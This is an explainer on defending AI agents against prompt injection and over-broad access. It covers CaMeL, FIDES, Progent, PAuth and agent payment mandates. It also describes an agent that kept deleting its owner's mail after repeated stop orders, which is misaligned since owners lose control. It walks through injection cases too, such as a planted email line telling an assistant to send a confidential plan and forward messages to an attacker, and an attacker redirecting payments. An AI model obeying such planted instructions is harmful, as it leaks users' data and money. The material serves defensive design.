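Some actions need no advance approval because the owner can undo them. An agent can move a message to the trash, for example, and mail services usually keep it there for some weeks. Google offers a permission that lets an application move mail to the trash but not delete it permanently, so the mail server itself can keep deletions reversible. Under that permission, even if Yue's agent had misread every instruction, she would have faced a tedious hour of restoring messages. The drawbacks are small. Unwanted messages take up space and remain a little longer, which may matter if the company has a legal duty to erase them.

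Undoing an action helps much less when the action disclosed information. The agent could delete Mac's report from the channel, but the colleagues who had read it would still know what it said. Payments fall in between, because a dispute can sometimes recover a card payment, but money sent to a thief by bank transfer is often lost.

For messages, a draft is the better protection. The agent writes the reply and its owner sends it, so the owner sees the text and the recipient together while both can still be changed. Because Microsoft has separate permissions for changing mail and sending it, Dana's administrator can let an assistant write drafts in her mailbox without letting it send mail. Google's permission for managing drafts also covers sending, so there the agent's software has to stop it from sending. Dana still has to approve each draft, so she may stop reading them carefully, and none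 go out while she is asleep.

A delay requires nothing from the owner unless something looks wrong. Nobody needs a monthly bank report at once, so Mac's could have waited in a queue for an hour while he received a notice of where it was going. Limiting the speed of bulk actions has a similar effect. Yue's messages to the agent run from 6:00 to 6:03. If the mail server had allowed only 20 deletions a minute, the agent could have deleted only about 60 emails in that time. Delays suit scheduled work and large batches, but an hour's delay would make a chat assistant useless. Delays also protect the owner only if they are awake and look at the notice.

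### Stopping a running agent

A delay helps only if the owner can stop the pending action. Yue ordered OpenClaw to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03, with no effect, although it had a stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply to her post on X saying that the word "stop" by itself would have ended the run. Two of Yue's messages contained the word, but alongside other words.

This suggests that OpenClaw's software treated the exact word as a command and passed everything else to the model as conversation. The model would then have had to interpret "STOP OPENCLAW" like any other message, perhaps only after finishing its current work. People in a panic don't remember exact commands, so an emergency control should be a button, on the phone as well as the computer, that stops the agent without relying on the model.

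The button should first block the software that sends the agent's tool calls, which is faster than revoking the agent's OAuth grant. Revoking the grant may leave the current access token working for up to an hour, which can be long enough to empty a mailbox. The button should then revoke the grant so that a copied token or a second program can't continue the job. It should also cancel queued and scheduled tasks, or the agent may resume the next morning.

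With shared connections like Mac's, stopping one agent may not be enough, because the others can still use the same accounts. A company with 6,000 agents needs to be able to stop one agent, all the agents of one employee, or everything connected to the payment system. It needs to list which connections each agent uses before an emergency happens.

The company also has to decide who may press the stop button. If only Dana can stop her agent, nobody can stop it while she is on a flight. If anyone in the channel can, a stranger could disrupt her work. A reasonable compromise is to let many colleagues stop an agent but only its owner or an administrator restart it, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a late one.

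An agent that stops halfway through paying 200 suppliers leaves 100 of them unpaid. If nobody has recorded which suppliers were paid, restarting the agent may pay some of them twice. The payment system can prevent double payments by giving each payment a unique number and refusing to process the same number again. Dana's company would need to set that up before giving the agent the job.

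## CaMeL: rules enforced outside the model

Summer Yue's instruction to wait failed because it existed only as text in her agent's context. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, puts such rules in ordinary software, where neither a faulty summary nor a planted email can change them. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that describes CaMeL, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues assumed that planted text will sometimes fool a language model and tried to limit what a fooled model can do.

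### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL splits the agent's work between two language models. The planner receives the owner's request and a description of the available tools, then writes a short program to carry out the request. It never receives the emails, files or web pages that the program will handle. The quarantined model reads that material and answers questions about it, but has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.

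Willison had proposed this division in April 2023. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the DeepMind team found a flaw in his version. The quarantined model can't act, but it can still return a false answer. If the program uses it to find Bob's address and a planted line makes it return an attacker's address instead, the program sends Bob's document to the attacker.

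CaMeL addresses this flaw with its interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line and makes every tool call itself. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. CaMeL calls the tags "capabilities" although they only describe values, whereas Hardy used the word for something that lets its holder use a thing.

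### One request with a planted instruction

Suppose Dana tells her assistant to "send Bob the document he asked for in his last email". Bob works for a supplier and wants the delivery schedule. Below his request, he forwarded someone else's message, which contains planted instructions for any AI assistant to send the redundancy plan to an outside address and then forward Dana's last ten messages there.

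The planner might write this program:

```
email    = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document does he want?", email)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is his address?", email)
document = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

1. The planner writes all five lines before anyone opens the email, so the planted text can't add a sixth.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as outside material.
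3. The quarantined model reads the email and answers the two questions. It can't forward ten messages because it has no tools. But suppose the planted text fools it into answering "redundancy plan" and giving the attacker's address. The interpreter tags both answers as coming from Bob's email.
4. The interpreter fetches the redundancy plan and tags it as readable only by Dana and two directors.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for outgoing mail. The address came from an untrusted email and isn't one of Dana's known contacts. Its owner also isn't among the people who may read the plan. Either fact is enough for the policy to refuse the call or ask Dana.

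If Bob's email had contained only his request, the program would have sent the schedule to Bob, a known contact, without asking Dana, provided he was allowed to read it. The planner could also have taken Bob's address from Dana's contacts, which would have kept the attacker's address out of the program.

### How labels spread

Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two properties that such labels usually record: integrity (whether the data is trusted) and confidentiality (who may see it).

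When the program computes a value from several others, the result takes the strictest label of each kind. It is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read it. For example, if Dana and Tom may read the printer's invoice, and Dana and Mei may read the supplier contract, only Dana may read a summary of both.

{Dana, Tom} ∩ {Dana, Mei} = {Dana}

Labels therefore become stricter as a task goes on, and after enough steps the agent may have no data it is allowed to send to anyone. Practical systems need a way to relax the labels. Zhou and Zhang distinguish endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which permits the release of restricted data. Someone at Dana's company has to decide who may authorize each.

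### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on the benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024). It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, travel and banking. It combines each task with every attack goal in the same setting, which gives 949 tests.

40 × 14 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 949

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025) compare CaMeL's published results with their own runs of an unprotected agent. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

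| | Unprotected | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but failed at many tasks that the unprotected agent could do. During attacks, the two performed about equally well on tasks, because planted instructions diverted the unprotected agent from them.

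CaMeL also processed 2.82 times as much input text and produced 2.73 times as much output. This is probably the less serious drawback, since the price of computing keeps falling. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version for agents that operate a computer screen cost $5.40 for 17 tasks with up to five attempts each. Most of that went to the planner, which had to write long plans covering every screen that might appear.

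CaMeL's policies cause some of the lost tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with policies off. They were presenting a rival design, so they had less reason than CaMeL's developers to tune its policies for good results.

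Garby and colleagues also show how much the planner's isolation protects against attacks without policies. In 97 of the 144 banking tests, the attack needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would not normally contain. The other 47 attacks could work through calls the program already made, such as a payment, and a few of these succeeded when policies were off.

Two attacks in the easier group also succeeded. Both used a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could run any tool the file named, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file.

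CaMeL impairs more recent models less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks, with a coordinating agent dividing each task among specialist agents. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures exclude a large part of the loss that Garby and colleagues found.

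### What CaMeL does not protect

CaMeL controls where data may go and which actions it may influence, but it can't verify that the data is true. If the planted text in Bob's email names last year's schedule, which Bob may also read, CaMeL will send him the wrong file. If Dana asks for a summary of her mail, a planted line can make the quarantined model leave something out.

One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a bill and pay it, and the attacker replaces the bill with a false one. CaMeL's developers counted the attack as successful in their tests but said the design isn't meant to prevent it. A policy could block every payment whose details come from an untrusted file, but then the agent couldn't pay genuine bills either.

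The policies can also be too loose or too strict. A rule that allows mail to any address at Bob's company will let a document go to a thief who has taken over a colleague's account there. If the rule allows only three named contacts, Dana will get many approval requests. Willison quotes the developers' admission that users have to write and maintain these policies, and says this makes him "deeply nervous" because he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's permission system after two decades in application security.

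The interpreter may have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that marks a customer as "not rich" only if the account balance is below a threshold. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips that line and never labels the mark as secret, even though the unchanged mark reveals that the balance is high. The program can then use the mark to decide whether to email an outsider. An attacker would still need the planner to write such a program, so this is more a flaw in the guarantee than a ready-made attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted form of Python with a simpler language that is easier to check.

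A system of several agents can fail even when each agent runs CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator included the resulting summary in its request to a third agent. The data's label was lost when one agent delegated to the next, so the third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

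Their fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL alone reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and adding the fix reduced it to zero.

CaMeL's rules apply only to calls that pass through its interpreter. A thief who copies a token, as happened at Vercel, can use it to contact the bank or mail server directly, and that service will accept the token unless it makes its own checks.

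### FIDES: labels in an ordinary agent

Some tasks don't suit a plan written in advance. If Dana asks her assistant to do whatever Bob's email requests, the planner can't know which steps to write. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to read something before it can choose its next step.

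Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and gives the model only a name for it. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text, or ask a quarantined model about the contents. FIDES checks the data's labels against a policy before any call that could do harm.

For example, Dana might ask her assistant to add any meeting requested in her last three emails to her calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no to whether they request a meeting. If the answer is yes, the main model asks it to extract the date and place, and passes them to the calendar without reading them. A one-word answer leaves an attacker almost no room for an instruction. But Zhou and Zhang warn that it can still do damage when the question is whether someone has approved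 a confidential draft for release. Limiting the answer to one word doesn't give the source of the information the authority to approve anything.

With policies on, FIDES stopped every real attack in the AgentDojo tests. Using GPT-4o, it completed about 50% of ordinary tasks, averaged over the four settings, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. An ordinary agent under the same policies completed 42%, because reading one untrusted email barred it from many later actions. Costa and colleagues left the yes-or-no feature out of these tests, so the results don't show how much it would help.

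### Progent: rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares each tool call and its arguments with a list of written rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It doesn't label data. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

At first, the rules let the agent search only for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's own Slack account, so a language model proposes new rules that allow those steps. Ordinary software compares the old rules with the new ones. It accepts a change that only removes permissions, but requires approval for a change that adds any. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. If the model proposed a rule to allow it, the software would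 hold the proposal for approval because it adds a permission.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss of ordinary work. This test approved every new permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. When people reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval. But those reviewers were taking part in an experiment, and Dana might approve changes less carefully on a busy afternoon.

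Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL because it can sit between the agent and its tools, but it doesn't track where a value came from. A rule could limit Dana's assistant to sending mail to Bob, which would block mail to the attacker's address. But unless the rule also named the document, planted text could still determine which document the assistant attached.

### The case for training models instead

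Developers can also train models to ignore planted instructions and use monitoring software to catch the attempts that get through. The best evidence for this approach is that the newest models already resist most standard attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same 949 attacks on each of their models without CaMeL. GPT-4.1 followed the planted instruction in 36.1% of the tests, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 also completed 87% of the ordinary tasks. CaMeL could only have reduced the amount of useful work GPT-5.5 did on this test.

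A trained model might also notice things that CaMeL can't, such as an unfamiliar payee on a bill or a sudden change of style in Bob's email. CaMeL's labels show only that the text came from outside. Dana's company doesn't have to write policies for training, and the agent can still read an email before deciding what to do. Restrictions that block half of the banking tasks may not protect anyone, because employees will switch them off.

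Filters can also work well on the standard tests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a second model to remove suspicious instructions from everything the agent's tools returned. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed 74% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.6% for CaMeL. But they took this partly as evidence that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, and called for tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence.

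OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13% of instructions injected into outside material (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). An agent that reads email faces the second kind of attack, which succeeded 2.87% of the time, 287 times as often as the first.

Such rates mean little without the number of attempts. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the model's February 2026 system card, a developer's published report on tests of a model. Digital Applied (2026) takes the coding figure for Claude Fable 5 from that model's June system card.

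| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Fable 5, AgentDojo with several agents | 1 per test | 1.5% |
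| GPT-5.5, AgentDojo with several agents | 1 per test | 0% |

Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since released Fable and Mythos 5.2, whose card has a separate section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Attackers who adapt do much better than the lowest figures suggest. In a July test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts against its coding agent succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts, according to Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026). In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits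 from such results, but one working attack is enough to show that a model isn't immune.

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents using software that repeatedly revises attacks to make them work. The attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time against Claude Code, the most resistant agent tested, and 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's development kit. Some attacks used malicious tools as well as planted text, and the models included older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents were more vulnerable in email, chat and calendars than in payment and shopping services, which they seemed to treat with more caution. An attack can combine both kinds of service. In one example, the attacker used planted messages to replace the user's emergency contact with the attacker's own details, and then to request that the agent send that contact a deposit.

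### Ten thousand outside messages

Suppose training reduces the success rate to 1% per attack, and Dana's assistant reads 10,000 messages from outside the company. If every message were an attack, about 100 would succeed. Most messages are harmless, so the risk depends on how many are attacks. The table is calculated as if each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Attacks among 10,000 messages | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
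|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The attack success rate in the first row might be acceptable for one careful person. But Dana's company has 6,000 agents, and if each received ten attacks, the company could expect 600 of those 60,000 attacks to succeed.

6,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 600

Not every successful attack would cause a loss, and the attacks wouldn't be fully independent. With Opus 4.6, each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the actual success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, so attacks must fail repeatedly in some situations. This dependence can make things worse for a company whose agents all use the same model, because one email sent to all 6,000 agents might fail everywhere or succeed in thousands of mailboxes at once.

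For 100 attacks to have less than a 1% chance of any success, each attack's chance of success would have to be below about 1 in 10,000. A benchmark with 949 tests can't establish a rate that low. GPT-5.5 scored zero, but the 95% interval that Peters-Gill and colleagues report includes true rates of up to 0.4%. At a rate of 0.4%, 100 attacks would have a 33% chance of at least one success.

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

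CaMeL's scores of zero have the same statistical limit. But one reason to expect them to hold outside the benchmark is that rewording the email doesn't change its label. An attacker has to find a bad policy, a fault in the interpreter or an action that the policy allows, and a company can look for those in advance.

The two approaches also work together. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted most attacks, and Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent using it from 6.8% to 0.5%. Better models also seem to complete more of their tasks under restrictions, since the strongest models lost the fewest tasks under CaMeL. A company could reasonably let a well-trained model read and draft freely, and enforce rules outside the model for payments, deletions and emails to new addresses.

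### From research code to products

The evidence for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent comes from research software. Microsoft's researchers published a tutorial with code for FIDES, which lets developers try the method but doesn't show that Copilot uses it. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues added Progent to agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's development kit, and to the coding agent OpenHands. This doesn't show that the companies behind these products adopted the design.

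Some commercial products enforce simpler rules outside the model. Slash holds a payment until its user confirms it, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits what ChatGPT can send over the network. Neither rule requires the software to know which email prompted the action. To track this, a vendor would have to label data from every connected service and preserve the labels as the data moves between services. Each customer would also have to decide what the labels permit.

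## PAuth: permission for one payment instead of all payments

CaMeL checks an action before it leaves the agent's software, but Dana's bank can't tell whether that check took place. It can confirm only that the token is genuine and that its scope covers transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes OAuth unsuitable for agents. If Dana tells an agent to send Bob $100, the bank can ask her only whether the agent may make transfers. Once she agrees, the agent can send any amount to anyone, because the bank doesn't know that her instruction was to send $100 to Bob.

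PAuth (short for Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization) has the bank work out from Dana's own request which payment to expect. The bank makes that payment without further questions and asks her about any other.

### Why narrower scopes and spending caps fall short

An OAuth scope allows a kind of action, whereas Dana wants to allow one payment of a particular amount to a particular payee. If the bank offered a separate scope for each combination of 200 suppliers and 50 ranges of amounts, it would need 10,000 scopes.

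200 × 50 = 10,000

A scope for paying the printer between $100 and $110 would still let the agent pay $109 when Dana owes $101. No list of scopes could include "a quarter of what I owe on my credit card", because nobody knows that amount until the agent looks up the balance.

A spending cap is much simpler, and most companies should probably set one, because it limits the loss whatever else goes wrong. But it doesn't ensure that each payment is correct. Under a cap of $500 per payment, an agent that Dana told to pay $100 could pay $499, and could do so 40 times for a total of $19,960. A card number that works only once, like the one Muse gets from Link, prevents repeat payments but not a mistake in the first one.

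A monthly budget limits how much one agent can spend, but the combined limit for a company's agents can still be large. If each of the 6,000 agents at Dana's company may spend $500 a month, the company could lose $3 million in a month without any agent exceeding its budget. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on accumulated actions among the main gaps in existing designs.

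The bank could instead ask Dana to confirm every step, but people who get many requests tend to approve them without reading them. Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, of which 26 need at least five tool calls and another 18 need three or four. If the rest need at least one each, confirming every call would take at least 240 approvals.

26 × 5 + 18 × 3 + 56 × 1 = 240

Some of those approvals would concern intermediate figures that the user never mentioned. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, requiring a human decision for each action defeats the purpose of delegating, but without any limit on individual actions, nothing restricts the agent after the first consent.

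### Paying a quarter of a Citi balance

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase bank account. The two banks are only illustrations.

1. The user checks the wording of the task and signs it cryptographically, so the agent can't change it unnoticed.
2. The agent's software sends the signed text to both banks, with descriptions of the tools that each bank offers.
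3. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program. Chase never runs this program. Ordinary software extracts from it the one call that Chase should expect, along with everything that determines the call's details. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice. Citi derives its own slice, which expects a request for the balance.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns an envelope, which contains the figure ($400), a note of where it came from, and Citi's signature.
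5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, divides $400 by four and compares the result with the requested amount. They match, so Chase makes the payment without asking the user.

In simplified form, Chase's slice is:

```
transfer(from   = user's Chase account,
         to     = user's Citi card,
         amount = Citi balance / 4)
```

If the agent asks Chase to pay $101, or to send $100 to anyone other than Citi, the request doesn't match the slice. Chase then asks the user to approve or refuse that exact payment. The check works the same way whether a planted email, malware or a mistake caused the change. The agent also can't claim that the balance is $2,000, because it can't forge Citi's signature.

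A slice can include conditions too. In another version of the task, the user wants to pay only if the balance is over $1,000. Chase would then allow a payment of $300 on a balance of $1,200, but would ask before paying anything on a balance of $400.

Sharma and colleagues compare this to buying a house through an escrow company, which holds the buyer's money and pays the other parties as the contract requires. The buyer signs one contract, and the company has no claim on the buyer's account after the sale.

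PAuth can work alongside CaMeL or Progent. A company's policies limit what its agents may ever do, and PAuth checks whether a particular action is part of the task the user requested. With PAuth, Summer Yue's mail server would have required her approval before deleting any messages.

### The AuthBench results

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench. It has 100 harmless tasks, of which 95 are based on AgentDojo's four settings and five are new shopping tasks. For each task, they ran the correct steps and then sent adversarial calls that changed a detail such as the payee or amount, used a tool the task didn't need, or would have skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all the harmless tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. The results were the same on OpenClaw, with each group of tools on its own server.

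In these results, "blocked" means the service asked the user for approval. If Dana approves the $101 payment without reading the request, the payment still goes through.

The perfect score on harmless tasks also depended on rewriting some of them. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question to the user. The other 29 referred to a file or web page, or left out a detail. One was to "check and update my rent payment for the next month", and the rewritten version added the new amount.

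The 634 blocked calls are weaker evidence than they appear, because once a slice is correct, ordinary software compares each call with it and always rejects a changed payee or amount. The language model's translation of the task is less certain. Even if the 100 tasks were a random sample of real requests, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about 3%.

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The tasks weren't a random sample, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that most are clear and self-contained, which favours PAuth. Only the five shopping tasks, which the researchers wrote themselves, were designed to test how values pass from one service to another, as in the Citi example.

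Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them correct, but one that the paper prints looks doubtful. In that task, the user has moved and wants the standing order for rent to go to a new landlord. The slice allows the change only if an existing order already pays the new landlord, but someone who has just moved would normally have one that pays the old landlord. The test account may have contained a suitable order. In ordinary use, the bank would probably have to ask the user about a change they had already requested, which is inconvenient but safe.

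### Clear tasks and careful readers

OAuth grants too much access even when a request is perfectly clear, so Sharma and colleagues treat unclear language as a separate problem. But PAuth depends much more than OAuth on how people word their requests. *Authorization is the other half of executable intent* gives the example of an agent asked to resolve a customer's billing dispute. The agent needs that customer's invoices but not payroll records, and people don't write this down because a human colleague would know it.

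Even a fairly precise request can allow a payment to the wrong person. The user who moved house also asks the agent to refund $10 that a friend has just sent. The slice for the refund finds the first incoming payment of $10 in a list of recent transactions and allows $10 to go back to its sender. If a colleague had also sent the user $10 for lunch, the bank might accept a refund to the colleague instead of the friend.

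Office payments often depend on documents from outside the company. If Dana writes "pay the printer's invoice", the bank's model can't predict the amount or the account number, because both are in the invoice. With PAuth, either the bank asks Dana to approve the payment when the agent requests it, or the agent reads the invoice first and proposes a new task that includes the details, for Dana to check and sign. Neither protects her from a false invoice unless she notices that the account number is unfamiliar.

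PAuth therefore depends on users reviewing each task carefully before they submit it. Reading one task should be easier than approving five calls, so Dana may well be more careful. But the paper includes no study of real users, and PAuth can't protect Dana from an instruction she signs by mistake.

### Translation errors and repeated payments

If a bank's model translates a task wrongly, the user usually gets an unnecessary question. A theft would go through only if the mistaken slice matched the thief's account number and amount, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

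A deliberate attack on the translation is harder to rule out. Sharma and colleagues argue that nobody can plant instructions for the bank's model because it has no access to outside data. But the model also reads tool descriptions from the other connected services, and a hostile service could perhaps hide an instruction in its description. The reported tests don't include such an attack.

PAuth also needs protection against repeated payments. Its stated guarantee covers the details of each call, and a second payment of $100 to Citi would have the same details as the first. The paper says that no permission remains after the task, but the matching rules it describes don't count how many times a bank has accepted a call, and its listed kinds of adversarial call don't include repeating a correct payment. Sharma and colleagues rely on the bank's own security to stop calls replayed from another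 session. The unique payment numbers that prevent double payments after a restart would also prevent these repeated payments.

### What services would have to learn and change

PAuth gives services more information about the user. Chase learns the Citi balance, and it must also receive the text of the task to know which call to expect. In the software the researchers tested, every connected service receives the full text, even if the task doesn't involve it. If Dana asks her agent to pay a lawyer for advice on redundancies, her calendar provider would receive that sentence. Sending the text only to the services involved would reduce this disclosure.

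The extra computing is cheap. Translating a task cost $0.002 to $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the type of task. This cost applies separately to each service, so a task involving five services would cost at most about $0.19 at those rates.

Persuading banks and mail providers to change their systems is likely to be harder. Sharma and colleagues suggest that, for less sensitive services, a company could run a trusted intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens and does the checks. The service wouldn't need to change, but an intruder who took over the intermediary would get the tokens, as happened at Context.ai. PAuth is still a research design, and its tests used imitation services and invented data.

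### Rich Authorization Requests

An existing OAuth extension, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), lets an application describe a single payment in its request for access. Its main example is a transfer of €123.50 to "Merchant A", with the merchant's account number and a payment reference.

The bank shows the user the details and asks for consent, but the user doesn't sign anything. The bank then attaches the approved details to the token, and its systems enforce them. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, the bank must reject a request with fields it doesn't recognise, so an application can't add a condition that the bank would silently ignore.

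If Dana wants to pay one supplier a known amount, this approach offers most of what PAuth does, and the bank doesn't need a language model. It is awkward when one step depends on another. For the Citi payment, the agent would have to look up the balance, calculate the amount and then go back to the user for consent. Sharma and colleagues object that this amounts to asking the user to confirm every call. That is a good objection for tasks with many steps, but a company that pays its suppliers one at a time may not mind the confirmations.

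The extension doesn't help if Dana approves the wrong payee, and it doesn't cover whether the goods she paid for were the ones she wanted.

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) has been a proposed internet standard since May 2023, but it is still hard for a general-purpose agent to use. Zehavi (2026) of Raiffeisen Bank International points out in the draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that RAR gives applications no standard way to discover which details a service accepts. Developers have to arrange this with each service separately, which is manageable for an accounting program that works with three banks but much less so for an agent that connects to thousands of services.

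### Google's signed mandates

When an agent goes shopping, the seller also needs to know what the buyer wanted. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which signed records called mandates set out what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the payment. The checkout mandate goes to the seller, while the payment mandate goes to the company that supplies the card details, to the seller's payment processor and, where relevant, to the card network.

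If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign both mandates. The signing screen must run on ordinary software with no language model, so a misled agent can't describe one basket and get a signature for another. The shop signs the basket as well, and a digital fingerprint ties the user's approval to that exact version.

If the user will be absent when the agent makes a purchase, the user signs a set of limits instead. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent first repeats its understanding of the request, and the user confirms it, perhaps with a fingerprint. When the price drops, the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check that the purchase is within the user's limits. If the shop finds the request too vague, it can require the user to come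 back and confirm.

AP2 also accepts a signature from an agent provider on a trusted list in place of the user's own. A mandate signed this way shows only what the provider claims the user approved, so the user has to rely on the provider's records and security.

A misled agent might try to use the same limits at two shops. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting its mandates again unless the first attempt was rejected, but this works only if the agent's software obeys the rule. The second shop might not know about the first, but a card network that received both payment mandates would be better able to notice.

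### Mastercard's limits and Visa's agent signatures

In March 2026, Mastercard published *Verifiable Intent*, a related scheme it developed with Google. The scheme uses a chain of signed records, each of which identifies the key required to sign the next.

| Who signs | What the record covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the card credentials | The user's identity, card and device key | About a year |
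| User who is present | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
| User who will be absent | Limits on the purchase, and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Agent acting alone | The final purchase within those limits | About 5 minutes |

In the last case, the card network checks the payment record and the shop checks the basket. Software can enforce the amount, the payee and the shop, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only for information. Suppose a user asks for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. The agent could buy a child's racket and still pass the checks, unless the user had also limited the purchase to particular items. As is usual with a spending cap, it could also spend $299 when $150 would have been enough.

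According to another draft submitted to the IETF, these limits don't account for circumstances at the time of purchase. Dana might give her agent 30 days to reorder paper for an office that closes after a week. The signature and the price limit would still be valid.

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops identify agents. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature to tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. This check doesn't stop an approved agent from ordering the wrong item.

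### When the agent buys the wrong thing

The shop or a payment company should refuse a purchase that exceeds the user's signed limits. A purchase within the limits will normally go through even if it isn't what the user wanted. AP2 lets the parties use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute but leaves others to decide how to resolve it. Mastercard's specification also excludes dispute resolution, though Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, says the records will help people settle disputes quickly and fairly.

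The evidence may help the shop more than the buyer. If Dana signed a basket containing size 38 shoes, the shop can prove that she approved them, even if she had asked her agent for size 42. If she signed only a price limit, the records show that the agent stayed within the limit but may not show whether it bought the right shoes. Neither specification determines whether Dana, the shop or the agent's maker bears the loss.

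### How far the payment schemes are in use

In April 2026 Google and Mastercard contributed their schemes to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, for review and further development. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. AP2 has reached version 0.2 and has working code samples. Mastercard published Verifiable Intent as a version 0.1 draft with sample code, and Fourez said the company would build it into Agent Pay, its service for agents, in the following months. These documents describe how the schemes should work but give no figures for real purchases.

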